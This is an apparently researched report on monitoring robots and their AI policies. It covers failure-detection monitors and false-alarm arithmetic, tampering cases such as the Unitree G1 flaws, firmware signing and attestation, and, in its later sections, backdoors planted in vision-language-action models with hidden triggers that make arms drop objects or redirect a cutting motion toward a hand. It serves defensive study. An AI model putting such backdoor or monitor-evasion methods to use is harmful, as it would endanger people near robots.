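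Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good runs without an alarm. With π0.5 controlling a real arm, Hide-and-Seek reached 91% on new tasks with cubes and 97% on new kitchen tasks. The better version of SAFE reached 80% and 88%. On the cube tasks used in training, SAFE did slightly better, with 99% against Hide-and-Seek's 97%. These figures are averages over thresholds with target false alarm rates of 15% to 25%, rates that would be too high for most workplaces.

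### Falling behind schedule

A robot's internal activity can also reveal how far it has got with its task. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate the share of the task that remains by taking a weighted sum of the numbers inside π0.5. They set the weights using successful demonstrations, in which the share remaining falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor's score is:

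score = estimated share remaining − (1 − time elapsed / average length of a good run)

Suppose good runs last 20 seconds on average. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If an estimated 60% remains instead, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if that score is above its threshold. A robot that is ahead of schedule never causes an alarm.

In 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the monitor caught 64% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate. On average, the first alarm came 60% of the way through the run, and only 19% of failures had triggered an alarm by the halfway point. Two versions of SAFE caught 72% and 77% of failures on the same runs, but they were trained on 300 failed runs as well as 300 successful ones.

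Results on a real arm depended heavily on the task. The monitor's AUROC for telling good moments from bad ones was 0.92 when the arm moved an open bag of sweets, but 0.26, which is worse than guessing, when it poured coffee beans into a bowl. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that beans can spill by chance even when the arm moves as it did in training, and that a few spilled beans take up very little of the image. Each task had only 20 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

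### Predicting what the next action will do

A robot may look fine just before it makes a mistake. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor meant to assess the next action before the robot carries it out. One network learns from good and failed runs to estimate how risky a camera image looks. A second network uses the current image and the planned actions to predict how the first network would represent the scene afterwards. The monitor converts this prediction into a future risk and raises an alarm if either the present or the future risk is too high.

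To check that the prediction depended on the planned actions, Liu and colleagues replaced those actions with ones from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The benefit of looking ahead was still modest. In the same tests, a monitor that used only the current image had a balanced accuracy of 74%, and its first alarm came on average 45% of the way through a failed run. The first alarm came at 41% with the predictor alone and at 33% with the two together. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

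On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so nobody knows how many failures stopping the robot in time would have prevented.

### Monitoring without access to the policy

Operators can monitor a robot even if they cannot see its policy's internal activity or plans. RoboMonitor, from the engineering company Siemens, uses only the cameras and the written instruction to estimate which step the robot is on, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is finished. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026, *RoboMonitor*) first trained it on 25 hours of robot recordings to predict how a scene would change after given commands. They then used up to 100 runs in which people had marked the steps of the task, the failures and the moment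 of completion.

In a real packing cell, two robot arms picked up reels, passed them from one arm to the other and placed them in a box. Over 40 trials, RoboMonitor caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them and completed 35 trials. In 40 simulated trials of a tool-sorting task, RoboMonitor caught 11 of 12 failures.

The monitor never triggered an unnecessary recovery in either set of trials. By the same reasoning as for rare violations, seeing none in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% per trial. The trials also used only tasks from its training, so they don't show how well it would handle a new task.

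### Choosing a monitor

The best choice depends partly on what the operator has access to and how quickly an alarm has to come.

| Monitor | What it uses | Does it need failed runs for training? | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Batches of plans; video and the instruction | No | About 160 ms for the plans, 14 s for the vision-language model |
| FIPER | The policy's summary of the images; batches of plans | No | About 160 ms |
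| SAFE | The policy's internal activity | Yes | Under 1 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek | The policy's internal activity | Yes | About 1 ms |
| Progress Probes | The policy's internal activity | No | About 0.03 ms |
| ReAP | Camera images and planned actions | Yes | About 14 ms |
| RoboMonitor | Camera images and the instruction | Yes, with the failures marked | 180–200 ms |

The times were measured on different computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Liu and colleagues measured the 160 ms for batches of plans with π0.5, which takes 67 ms to produce a single plan.

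A monitor that works well with one policy may fail with another. Agia developed Sentinel's consistency check on small policies that each did one task. *SAFE* tested the same check on new tasks and found an AUROC of 0.85 with one VLA model, π0-FAST, but only 0.48 with the closely related π0. Bhardwaj and colleagues also got 0.48 with π0.5. Smaller batches may be one reason for the low scores. *SAFE* generated 10 plans at a time because large models are slow, while the original check used 256. Both teams were also comparing the check with their own monitors.

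Monitors that look for unfamiliar images work less well on new tasks, where almost everything is unfamiliar. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations, the AUROC of FIPER's image score fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.66 on new ones, while the AUROC of its measure of indecision rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

A monitor can also score well just by measuring how long a run lasts. In LIBERO, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one continues until time runs out. A monitor that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly, so SAFE cut all the runs of a task to the same length before comparing scores. Römer and colleagues found a similar problem with running totals like Sentinel's, which detected failures late and mostly because failed runs last longer. An operator can check for this by comparing any monitor with a timer that raises an alarm when a run takes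 unusually long.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor is usually wrong when it raises an alarm if failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of runs fail, and that a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. In 10,000 runs, the operator can expect these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
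| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. The monitor is still useful, because only about 1 in 940 of the runs without an alarm is bad, compared with 1 in 100 of all runs. But staff may stop checking alarms if about five out of six are false.

Experiments can hide this problem because they often use equal numbers of good and failed runs. There, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. Before relying on a published result, operators should recalculate it with the failure rate at their own site. On average, FIPER detected 91% of failures but also raised alarms in 35% of good runs. If 1% of runs failed, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be right. Its tests used deliberately difficult scenes, so it would probably do better in ordinary work.

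Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few failures. If the monitor in the example caught every failure, 17% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught 90% of failures but its false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, 65% of its alarms would be right. A conformal threshold with a 0.5% target needs at least 199 good calibration runs, which a busy robot could provide within days.

Another option is to have a different monitor check each alarm before anyone is called. If the second monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both would raise an alarm on 81% of bad runs and 0.25% of good ones, and about 77% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. In practice, two monitors are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as when a shadow causes errors in both, so the improvement would be smaller. The robot can also respond to an unconfirmed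 alarm by slowing down, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

### When a robot does the wrong thing smoothly

A robot can do the wrong task while every score stays below its threshold. Suppose somebody asks for the soup, but the robot reaches for the butter, which it always picked up in training. The kitchen looks familiar, each plan agrees with the last, and the robot is on schedule. Its internal activity may resemble that of any successful run with the butter, and the predicted result of its next action, a gripper holding butter, also looks like part of a good run.

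A monitor trained on labelled failures might detect this failure if its training included similar mistakes. A monitor that compares the video with the instruction has a better chance, which is why adding a vision-language model to Sentinel helped so much with smooth failures. It still has to distinguish between two small packages, and the instruction has to include the details that matter.

The problem is worse when an unintended strategy completes the task. If the operator chooses calibration runs only by their end result, some may include a forbidden event, such as knocking over a glass on the way, and the monitor will treat that event as normal. The operator should therefore check each calibration run against the whole specification before using it to set a threshold.

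Deliberate interference can also leave all of these scores looking normal, so finding it requires other methods, such as residual tests for false sensor data and monitors designed to detect hidden triggers.

### Limits on speed, zones and force

A rule can stop dangerous behaviour without information about what the robot is trying to do. For example, an engineer can forbid a robot's hand from moving faster than 0.25 metres per second near a person, entering the space above a stove or pushing harder than a set force. A separate program compares the robot's commands and sensor readings with these limits and stops the robot if it breaks one. The limits don't come from training data, so they apply equally whether the robot is uncertain what to do or confidently doing the wrong thing.

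A program can check speed and zone limits before the robot moves, because each chunk of joint targets specifies the movement in advance. It can use ordinary geometry to convert those targets into a path for the hand, then reject the plan if the hand would move too fast or enter a forbidden zone. This is much simpler than predicting how the action will affect objects in the room, and it doesn't require another learned model.

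People move too, so the robot has to start stopping while they are still some distance away:

minimum distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The safety system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling another 0.15 metres. Over those 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers 0.35, so the system has to start reacting when they are at least 1.15 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor errors. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds, the distance before adding the margin falls to about 0.55 metres. Slowing down near people therefore lets the robot keep working closer to them.

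A force limit only takes effect after contact, so it works best with a speed limit. It can also conflict with the task, because pushing in a stiff plug may take more force than is safe against a person's finger. An engineer could allow the higher force only at the socket and only when nobody is within reach.

Rules work well for things a sensor can measure directly. A rule against putting dishes in the bin needs a way to recognise dishes, usually another learned model that makes its own errors. A robot that slowly and gently puts a patient's medicine in the wrong drawer breaks no limit on speed, zone or force. The operator needs a separate check for that, such as scanning the barcodes on the package and the drawer before the gripper opens.

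A rule should also specify a safe response, because stopping immediately isn't always safe. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its joints may fall on the person it was avoiding, and an arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil leaves the pan suspended over the floor. The engineer could have the walking robot lower itself to the ground, and the arm put the pan down at the nearest clear spot before it stops.

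## How can tampering with a robot's software, messages or sensors be detected?

An operator can check that a robot is running approved software, that its sensor readings fit its movements, and that records kept outside the robot agree with the robot's own. Each check covers a different part of the machine, so an intruder may pass one and fail another.

### Recent cases

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. One works over the robot's local network and the other starts from within Bluetooth range (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Laflamme says an intruder could spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the onboard AI models, alter the movement software and switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs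 about 40 kg (quoted in Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). One hacked G1 could also attack others nearby, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected by the Bluetooth flaw. In July, Unitree added a missing ownership check to its cloud service, which blocks the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it. The company released firmware 1.5.5.0 in September. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that this version also blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

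The second case involves Eiliko, a talking toy robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which the researcher Sammy Azdoufal gained access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. Azdoufal also remotely changed the memory and answers of a reporter's robot, which then called the reporter Martha and insisted that the Earth was flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. Energize Lab did not answer questions about the flaws, and TechSpot's October report mentioned no fix.

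Both cases are demonstrations by researchers, not known crimes. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) says the G1's Bluetooth flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. This is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited it, because the catalogue would also omit an attack that nobody noticed. Azdoufal had earlier gained access to nearly 7,000 DJI robot vacuums and reported the flaw instead of exploiting it (Fortune, 2026). DJI has reportedly fixed it.

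Attackers have sabotaged physical machinery, though. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) cites Stuxnet, a malicious program blamed for ruining many of Iran's nuclear centrifuges through their controllers. Many robots also remain exposed. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot flaws have a confirmed fix.

### Signed updates

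A signature lets a robot check where an update came from and whether anyone has changed it. The maker first runs the update through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

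The maker then uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The robot stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the file is recent, so an intruder could install an old, properly signed version with a known flaw. The robot can prevent this by refusing any version older than the one it already has.

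The method fails if outsiders have the secret. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), outsiders could get the key material that protected Unitree's firmware updates, so they could alter an update and the robot would still trust it. In February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products, but nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge.

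Signatures also depend on mathematics that may not stay secure. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that AI companies told the US National Security Agency about discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. If these discoveries also weaken signatures, makers will have to replace the signing method, which is difficult when it is built into a robot's chip.

### Secure boot

Secure boot checks signatures every time the robot starts. The first program comes from permanent memory in the chip, which an intruder can't rewrite over a network. Each program then checks the signature of the next one before running it, up to the operating system and the control software. If a check fails, the robot doesn't start or loads a safe backup.

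A successful start proves that the robot loaded programs the maker had approved. It doesn't rule out later changes, and both of Laflamme's attacks took over a robot that was already running. Restarting removes changes that exist only in working memory, but the intruder can return through the same flaw until somebody fixes it.

The chain of checks may also stop before it reaches the policy. A neural network's parameters are stored in a data file, so a system that checks only programs will load an altered policy without detecting the change.

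### Hashes of the policy

An operator can close this gap by hashing the policy file too. A policy with five billion two-byte parameters takes up 10 gigabytes, but its hash takes up only 32 bytes. If the hash matches the one recorded during testing, the robot has the same parameters as the tested policy.

The operator should also hash the settings used with the policy. For example, a robot may multiply the network's outputs by stored numbers to convert them into joint angles. Someone who raised those numbers by 10% would change every movement without changing the network's parameters.

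As the Eiliko case illustrates, a changed memory or prompt can alter a language model's answers while its parameters stay the same, so a hash of the parameters wouldn't detect the change. The operator could hash a fixed prompt, but a memory changes in normal use, so the operator needs a record of who changed it and when.

A perfect match doesn't show whether the policy was good in the first place. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how computer scientists planted a backdoor in a robot's AI model and triggered it with a secret code word. If a maker unknowingly signed a policy with such a backdoor, every robot in the fleet would have the correct hash and a valid signature. So would robots running a signed policy that had learned an unintended strategy, such as reaching for where the butter usually stands.

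### Remote attestation

If an operator requests the hash of a robot's policy from its main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can send the expected hash even after changing the policy. Remote attestation avoids this problem by using a separate security chip.

The chip has a register, R, that resets when the robot starts. Before each program runs, the program before it sends the new program's hash to the chip, which updates R:

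new R = hash of (old R, followed by the new program's hash)

The register's final value depends on every program and on their order. An intruder who takes over later can add to the register, but can't set it back to the expected value without restarting the robot. The policy's hash can go into the register in the same way.

To check the robot, the operator sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with R, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer recorded before the attack. If the signature is valid and R has the expected value, the robot with that chip loaded the expected software when it last started.

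This evidence is reliable only if the chip is secure. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for such chips, and that Caliptra's developers have since patched it.

Attestation evidence also goes out of date. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, studied the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon steers from a console. They warn that attestation may slow such a robot considerably and still leave a gap between checking a program and using it. The Raven II sends new motor commands every millisecond, so if an operator checked it once a minute, it would send 60,000 rounds of commands between checks. In their demonstration, malicious software altered the commands after the robot's own safety checks had approved them but before they reached the motors.

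### Comparing sensor readings with physics

An intruder can falsify messages or sensor readings without changing any files. But a robot's position, speed and motor forces have to be consistent with each other, and false values often aren't. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* describes the basic method, which is to model how sensor readings change over time and look for readings that don't fit the model.

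Suppose that a robot's joint is at 30° and its motor is turning it at 10° per second. After a tenth of a second, the joint should be at 31°. If the sensor reports 31.9°, the residual, r, is 0.9°. Friction or a heavy load could explain one such residual, so the monitor keeps a running total called a cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − b)

Here Sₜ is the total at step t, |rₜ| is the size of the residual regardless of its direction, and b is an allowance for normal errors. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of good readings doesn't delay a later alarm.

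With b = 0.5° and an alarm threshold of 3°, a steady residual of 0.9° adds 0.4° at each step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (degrees) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The total passes the threshold at the eighth step, 0.8 seconds after the false readings began. A single residual of 3.6° would cause an alarm immediately, while a steady residual of 0.6° would take 31 steps to cause one. A steady residual of 0.5° or less would never cause an alarm.

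Lowering b makes the test more sensitive but can cause false alarms. If normal residuals average 0.3° and the operator sets b to 0.2°, the total grows by about 0.1° per step and passes the threshold after about 30 steps, even if nobody has interfered. Some deviations will therefore always be too small to detect. They can still matter, because many predictions start from the last reported position. If a false reading drifts by 0.4° per step, the residual stays at only 0.4°, but the reading is wrong by 40° after 100 steps.

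The test also can't show whether a movement was a good idea. If a policy commands the arm to swing a knife towards somebody's hand and the arm does so accurately, the residual stays small.

### The first detectors for the Raven II and for drones

Alemzadeh and colleagues built a detector that predicts the effect of each motor command before the Raven II carries it out. Surgeons had advised that the instrument should never jump more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds. The detector uses a model of the motors and the three joints that position the instrument, and each prediction takes 0.011 milliseconds. To limit false alarms, it raises an alarm only if the predicted motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed are all abnormal.

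They compared it with the robot's existing safety checks in more than 3,000 simulated runs:

| What the attack altered | Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's inputs | New detector | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| The surgeon's inputs | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands | New detector | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Motor commands | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

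The new detector caught many more attacks, but it also raised more false alarms. Its false alarm rate was 12%, or about one in eight normal runs, which is too many if each alarm stops an operation. Its main advantage is that it raises the alarm before the instrument moves, while the existing checks often detected a jump only after it had happened.

Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend putting the detector in the small processor on the circuit board between the control computer and the motors. An intruder who had taken over the control computer would also have to break into that processor, which is harder to reach.

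Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, tested a similar method on eleven drones and ground vehicles, some real and some simulated. They recorded each vehicle on 20 missions and fitted equations that predict how it responds to commands. The monitor squares the difference between the predicted and measured values, averages this over a window of up to 4.7 seconds, and restarts. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, and restarting keeps brief disturbances, such as gusts, from adding up.

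The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 new missions per vehicle, 220 missions in total. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.4% per mission, by the same calculation as for rare violations. The monitor also caught every attack in 20 missions per vehicle, after an average of 0.2 seconds, and slowed the control program by less than 2.3%.

Detection took longer when an attack had a delayed effect. On one real drone, the monitor took 0.1 seconds to detect false tilt readings but 1.1 seconds to detect altered control settings, which took time to unbalance the drone. Extreme weather can resemble an attack. The prediction error stayed small in winds of up to 25 metres per second but rose sharply at 30.

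The equations are specific to each vehicle. Choi and colleagues found large errors when they used one drone's equations for another drone, or for the same drone with different control software. An operator therefore has to fit the equations again after a major software update. The same may be true after a change of payload, since extra weight changes how a drone responds.

Choi and colleagues assumed that attackers could interfere with a vehicle from outside but had no access to its software. Their monitor ran inside the control program, so an intruder with the kind of access Laflamme gained could switch it off. They also acknowledged that an attacker who imitated the vehicle's normal behaviour closely enough might avoid detection.

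### How small a change can a monitor detect?

In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest change to the surgical robot's data that a monitor can detect. They altered values in recordings of normal operation to imitate attacks, and a neural network scored each 227-millisecond window for signs of interference.

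A change counted as detectable if an altered window got a higher score than a normal one at least 90% of the time. By that standard, the network detected a sudden false jump in a joint's reported position when it was equivalent to 0.14 mm at the instrument's tip. A false reading that grew gradually over the window had to reach 1.30 mm, which is more than the 1 mm that surgery can tolerate.

That standard is too weak for an operating theatre. The monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a false alarm rate of 0.1% per decision would cause about 16 false alarms an hour. When Zhang and colleagues set a limit on false alarms first, they found no size of change that the monitor could reliably detect.

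They also tested two simple residuals. The first compares a motor's force with the joint's reported movement. It detected false position reports equivalent to 0.81 mm, but it couldn't detect a false target position, because the motor and joint still work together normally while moving to the wrong place. The second compares the target position with the reported one. It detected altered motor forces at 0.53 mm and false targets at 2.85 mm. The last two figures depend on a model of how the arm would have moved, since nobody attacked the real robot.

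Slow changes have to be checked for over longer periods. During six hours of normal work with a 500 g load, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8° from an external sensor's reading because the cables that move the arm had stretched. The drift in any one window was only about 0.000008°, too little to notice, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the joint about once an hour. Cable stretch affects two other motors as well, so if the reported position drifts and those motors show no sign of stretching, something else is causing the drift. This test detected drifts equivalent to 0.65 mm.

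They validated the slow test on a single joint. The test also assumes that an intruder can't falsify both sets of readings consistently, but Zhang and colleagues show that someone who knows the robot well could.

### Network and command logs

Logs can reveal an intruder even when the robot carries out the intruder's commands perfectly. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. A modified version of the app can join a live session alongside the real operator without being noticed. INCIBE knew of no fix when it published its advisory on the flaw. If the robot or its network recorded every connected controller, a simple rule could raise an alarm whenever a second one appeared.

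A company with many robots can look for accounts that have access to too many of them. DJI's servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and a rule that flagged any household account with more than ten robots would have caught this. Only the company can run this check, because a robot's owner can't see the company's logs.

Command logs are most useful when the operator keeps them at both the console and the robot. If the console numbers its messages and records what it sent, and the robot records what it received, comparing the logs will reveal messages that somebody changed, delayed, dropped or added. Bonaci and colleagues interfered with the connection to a Raven II while students used it to move rubber blocks. When messages arrived out of order, the robot skipped some of them and moved jerkily, which the students noticed immediately. A gap in the message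 numbers would reveal the same problem even if the movement looked smooth. A poor wireless connection also causes gaps, so the operator needs to know how many are normal at that site.

The comparison should include the video and sensor data that the robot sends back. Bonaci and colleagues expect false feedback to be harder to notice than false commands. A surgeon who sees a false picture will react sensibly to it, so the commands are genuine and the robot carries them out, but the instrument may still go to the wrong place.

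Some tampering is hard to detect from the surgeon's commands alone. Zhang and colleagues could detect a sudden jump equivalent to 0.29 mm this way, but not gradual changes or added noise of any size they tried. These changes looked normal because a surgeon's hand also drifts and trembles. Medical Design Briefs describes a related idea, "operator signatures", which researchers at the University of Washington were developing to recognise operators by how they move the controls. This might catch a stranger at the controls, but small changes to the real operator's commands would be much harder to spot.

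An intruder who controls a robot can edit any log stored on it, so the robot should send each new entry to another machine immediately. Tamper-proof records are especially important for reconstructing an attack.

### Independent sensors

If a check runs on the robot's main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can falsify the reading, the prediction and the alarm. The best protection is a sensor that the robot's computer can't alter, connected to a separate machine that raises the alarm. This is why Zhang and colleagues needed an external sensor for their slow test. In a warehouse, a ceiling camera could measure each robot's position, and the separate machine could compare it with the position the robot reports.

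Suppose the camera's typical error is 5 mm and the robot's is 2 mm. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two measurements is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4 mm. A difference of more than three times that, about 16 mm, should occur by chance in roughly 0.3% of comparisons. At ten comparisons per second, that would cause about 100 false alarms an hour. The operator can reduce them by tracking a cumulative sum of the differences instead of reacting to each one.

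The ceiling camera also detects slow drift, because it measures the robot's full position error, not just the change since the last reading. An error that grows by a fraction of a millimetre per step eventually becomes large enough to detect.

A second sensor helps less if the same attack works on both. A false satellite navigation signal would probably affect two receivers on the same drone, but not a camera pointed at the ground. A person can also act as an independent check, for example by comparing a drone's reported position with its camera view.

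The separate machine needs its own way to stop the robot, because an intruder could make the main computer ignore a request to stop. But Bonaci and colleagues found that an attacker could trigger the Raven II's emergency stop with a single network message and interrupt an operation at will. A stop circuit with its own wiring, which no network message can trigger, avoids both problems.

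## How can a hidden trigger in a learned policy be detected?

Testing a robot beforehand rarely reveals a hidden trigger, but a monitor can often detect one when it takes effect. In experiments, the best monitors have caught between about three-quarters and all of the runs in which a trigger appeared. However, a monitor that catches every case of one kind of backdoor can miss nearly every case of another.

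A backdoor works much like the shortcut that made a robot pull out a book the wrong way when the background was white. But someone plants a backdoor on purpose and chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

### How a backdoor gets into a policy

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger by adding training examples that pair it with a harmful action. The network learns this link as it learns any other. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns about this risk in services that adapt a robot's policy to a customer's needs, because these services accept outside data.

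A company can also download a model that already contains a backdoor. In *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026), Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University points out that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a third party. Rakin and colleagues planted a backdoor in the language model that planned a mobile robot's actions. The robot normally cut a plastic apple, but when two particular letters followed the command, it made the cutting motion on a model of a human hand instead.

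Training a downloaded model further on clean data doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested INFUSE, an attack that places the backdoor in parts of the network that later training barely changes. After further training on clean data, the policy succeeded in 93% to 98% of runs without the trigger and in none with it.

A third way to plant a backdoor is to manipulate the instructions given to a language model. Yang (2026), in *Silent Sabotage*, did this to the language models of simulated robots. The trigger was a rare sequence of a robot's own past actions.

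### Why ordinary tests miss it

A policy with a backdoor can do well on ordinary tests. Fu and colleagues used an attack called BadVLA to put a backdoor in the VLA model OpenVLA. On four groups of simulated tasks, the model succeeded in 94% to 98.6% of runs without the trigger. With the trigger, it failed all 500 runs in each group.

Doing more runs of the same kind does little to reveal a hidden trigger. If the trigger would appear by chance in one run out of 10,000, a test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of never including it. If the trigger is an object that nobody keeps on site, the tester could run the robot for years without the trigger ever appearing.

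Deliberately changing the scene reveals a backdoor only if the tester includes the trigger, and some backdoors need two triggers at once. One attack, DropVLA, takes effect only when the instruction contains a certain word and a red dot appears in the image, so a tester who tried each separately would not find it.

### What a backdoor can make a robot do

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector of the same name and tests it on backdoors with three kinds of effect. In the examples, a simulated robot's task is to put a tin of soup and a tin of tomato sauce in a basket.

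- **Task failure.** With BadVLA, the arm moves away from the tins and never finishes the task. The attacker doesn't need it to do anything else in particular.
- **A redirected goal.** With an attack called GoBA, the arm smoothly picks up a different object and carries it away.
- **A single harmful action.** With DropVLA, the arm reaches for a tin as usual, but the gripper opens at the wrong moment.

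A trigger that redirects a robot to a different goal is especially hard to detect because each movement looks normal. In one experiment, a real robot arm was told to put a carrot in a pot. When an aubergine was on the table as the trigger, the arm instead picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace. An arm might make the same movements if somebody had asked it to move the knife.

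### How TMT works

TMT looks for unusual activity inside the policy. It learns from trusted runs without a trigger, including ones where the robot failed its task, and needs neither an example of a trigger nor a clean copy of the policy. Whoever collects these runs has to be sure they contain no trigger.

The first part of the detector learns what the policy's input normally looks like. A VLA model converts patches of the camera image and pieces of the instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers. During training, TMT mixes these tokens with random noise, and a small network learns to predict the noise minus the original tokens. The network also receives the average of the tokens from the policy's previous decision as context.

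When TMT checks a new input, it adds no noise. Since the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then simply the tokens with their signs reversed. Adding the prediction to the tokens should give nearly zero:

first score = average of (token value + predicted value)²

Suppose one value in a familiar token is 0.8 and the network predicts −0.7. The sum is 0.1, and its square, 0.01, goes into the average. If the token is unfamiliar and the network predicts −0.2, the sum is 0.6 and its square is 0.36.

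The second part learns how tokens normally change as they pass from one layer of the policy's network to the next. A second small network takes the tokens in one layer and predicts how the next layer will change them. The second score is the average squared error for the tokens with the worst predictions. Leaving out the other tokens keeps hundreds of normal ones from lowering the average so much that a small trigger goes unnoticed.

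TMT raises an alarm if either score is above its threshold. Each threshold is calculated from good runs that weren't used in training. For the first score, TMT takes the highest value from each of these runs and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those values plus a margin.

### How well TMT works on new tasks

The main test used ten long simulated tasks from LIBERO, with one version of the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT for each backdoor. The researchers trained TMT on good runs from three tasks and tested it on the other seven.

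| Effect of the backdoor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average delay after the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure (BadVLA) | 100% | 0.57% | None |
| Redirected goal (GoBA) | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 decisions |
| Single harmful action (DropVLA) | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 decisions |

A decision means one new chunk of actions from the policy. With a delay of almost six chunks, the alarm may come too late to stop the gripper from opening the first time. A false alarm rate of 8.57% is also a problem in daily use, because triggers are presumably so rare that nearly all alarms would be false.

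The task-failure backdoor was the easiest to detect. A method designed to judge whether a robot's plans are reliable also caught every run with this backdoor, with a 4% false alarm rate, but it caught only 15% of the runs with a redirected goal. A high detection rate against BadVLA is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can detect other backdoors.

The researchers also tested redirected goals on a real arm controlled by π0.5. They trained TMT on two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. TMT caught every run with the trigger and raised no false alarms, though with only 60 good runs, the true false alarm rate could still be about 5%. A much simpler detector, which only measured how unfamiliar the robot's joint positions were, also got a perfect score, so this test doesn't show that TMT's added complexity was necessary. In simulation, however, the simple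 detector caught fewer than 1% of redirected runs.

### What the confirmation step needs

TMT's results on new tasks depend on it having already detected what it judges to be an attack on a familiar task. The second part of TMT monitors the step between just two of the network's many layers, and TMT chooses that step only after the first part flags a familiar-task run as suspicious. If the second part's prediction errors were also abnormal in that run, TMT treats the run as a confirmed attack and from then on monitors the step where the error stood out most.

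No person has to label the run as an attack, because the confirmation uses only the two kinds of score. But the second part cannot start working until the trigger has appeared during a familiar task. If the trigger first appears during a new task, only the first part is active. On new tasks, the first part alone caught 100% of runs with the task-failure backdoor, but only 0.57% of runs with the redirected goal and 15.2% of runs with the single harmful action.

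A harmless anomaly could also pass the confirmation step and cause TMT to monitor the wrong layers. An operator could reduce this risk by having someone review the flagged run before accepting the choice of layers.

### What the comparison leaves open

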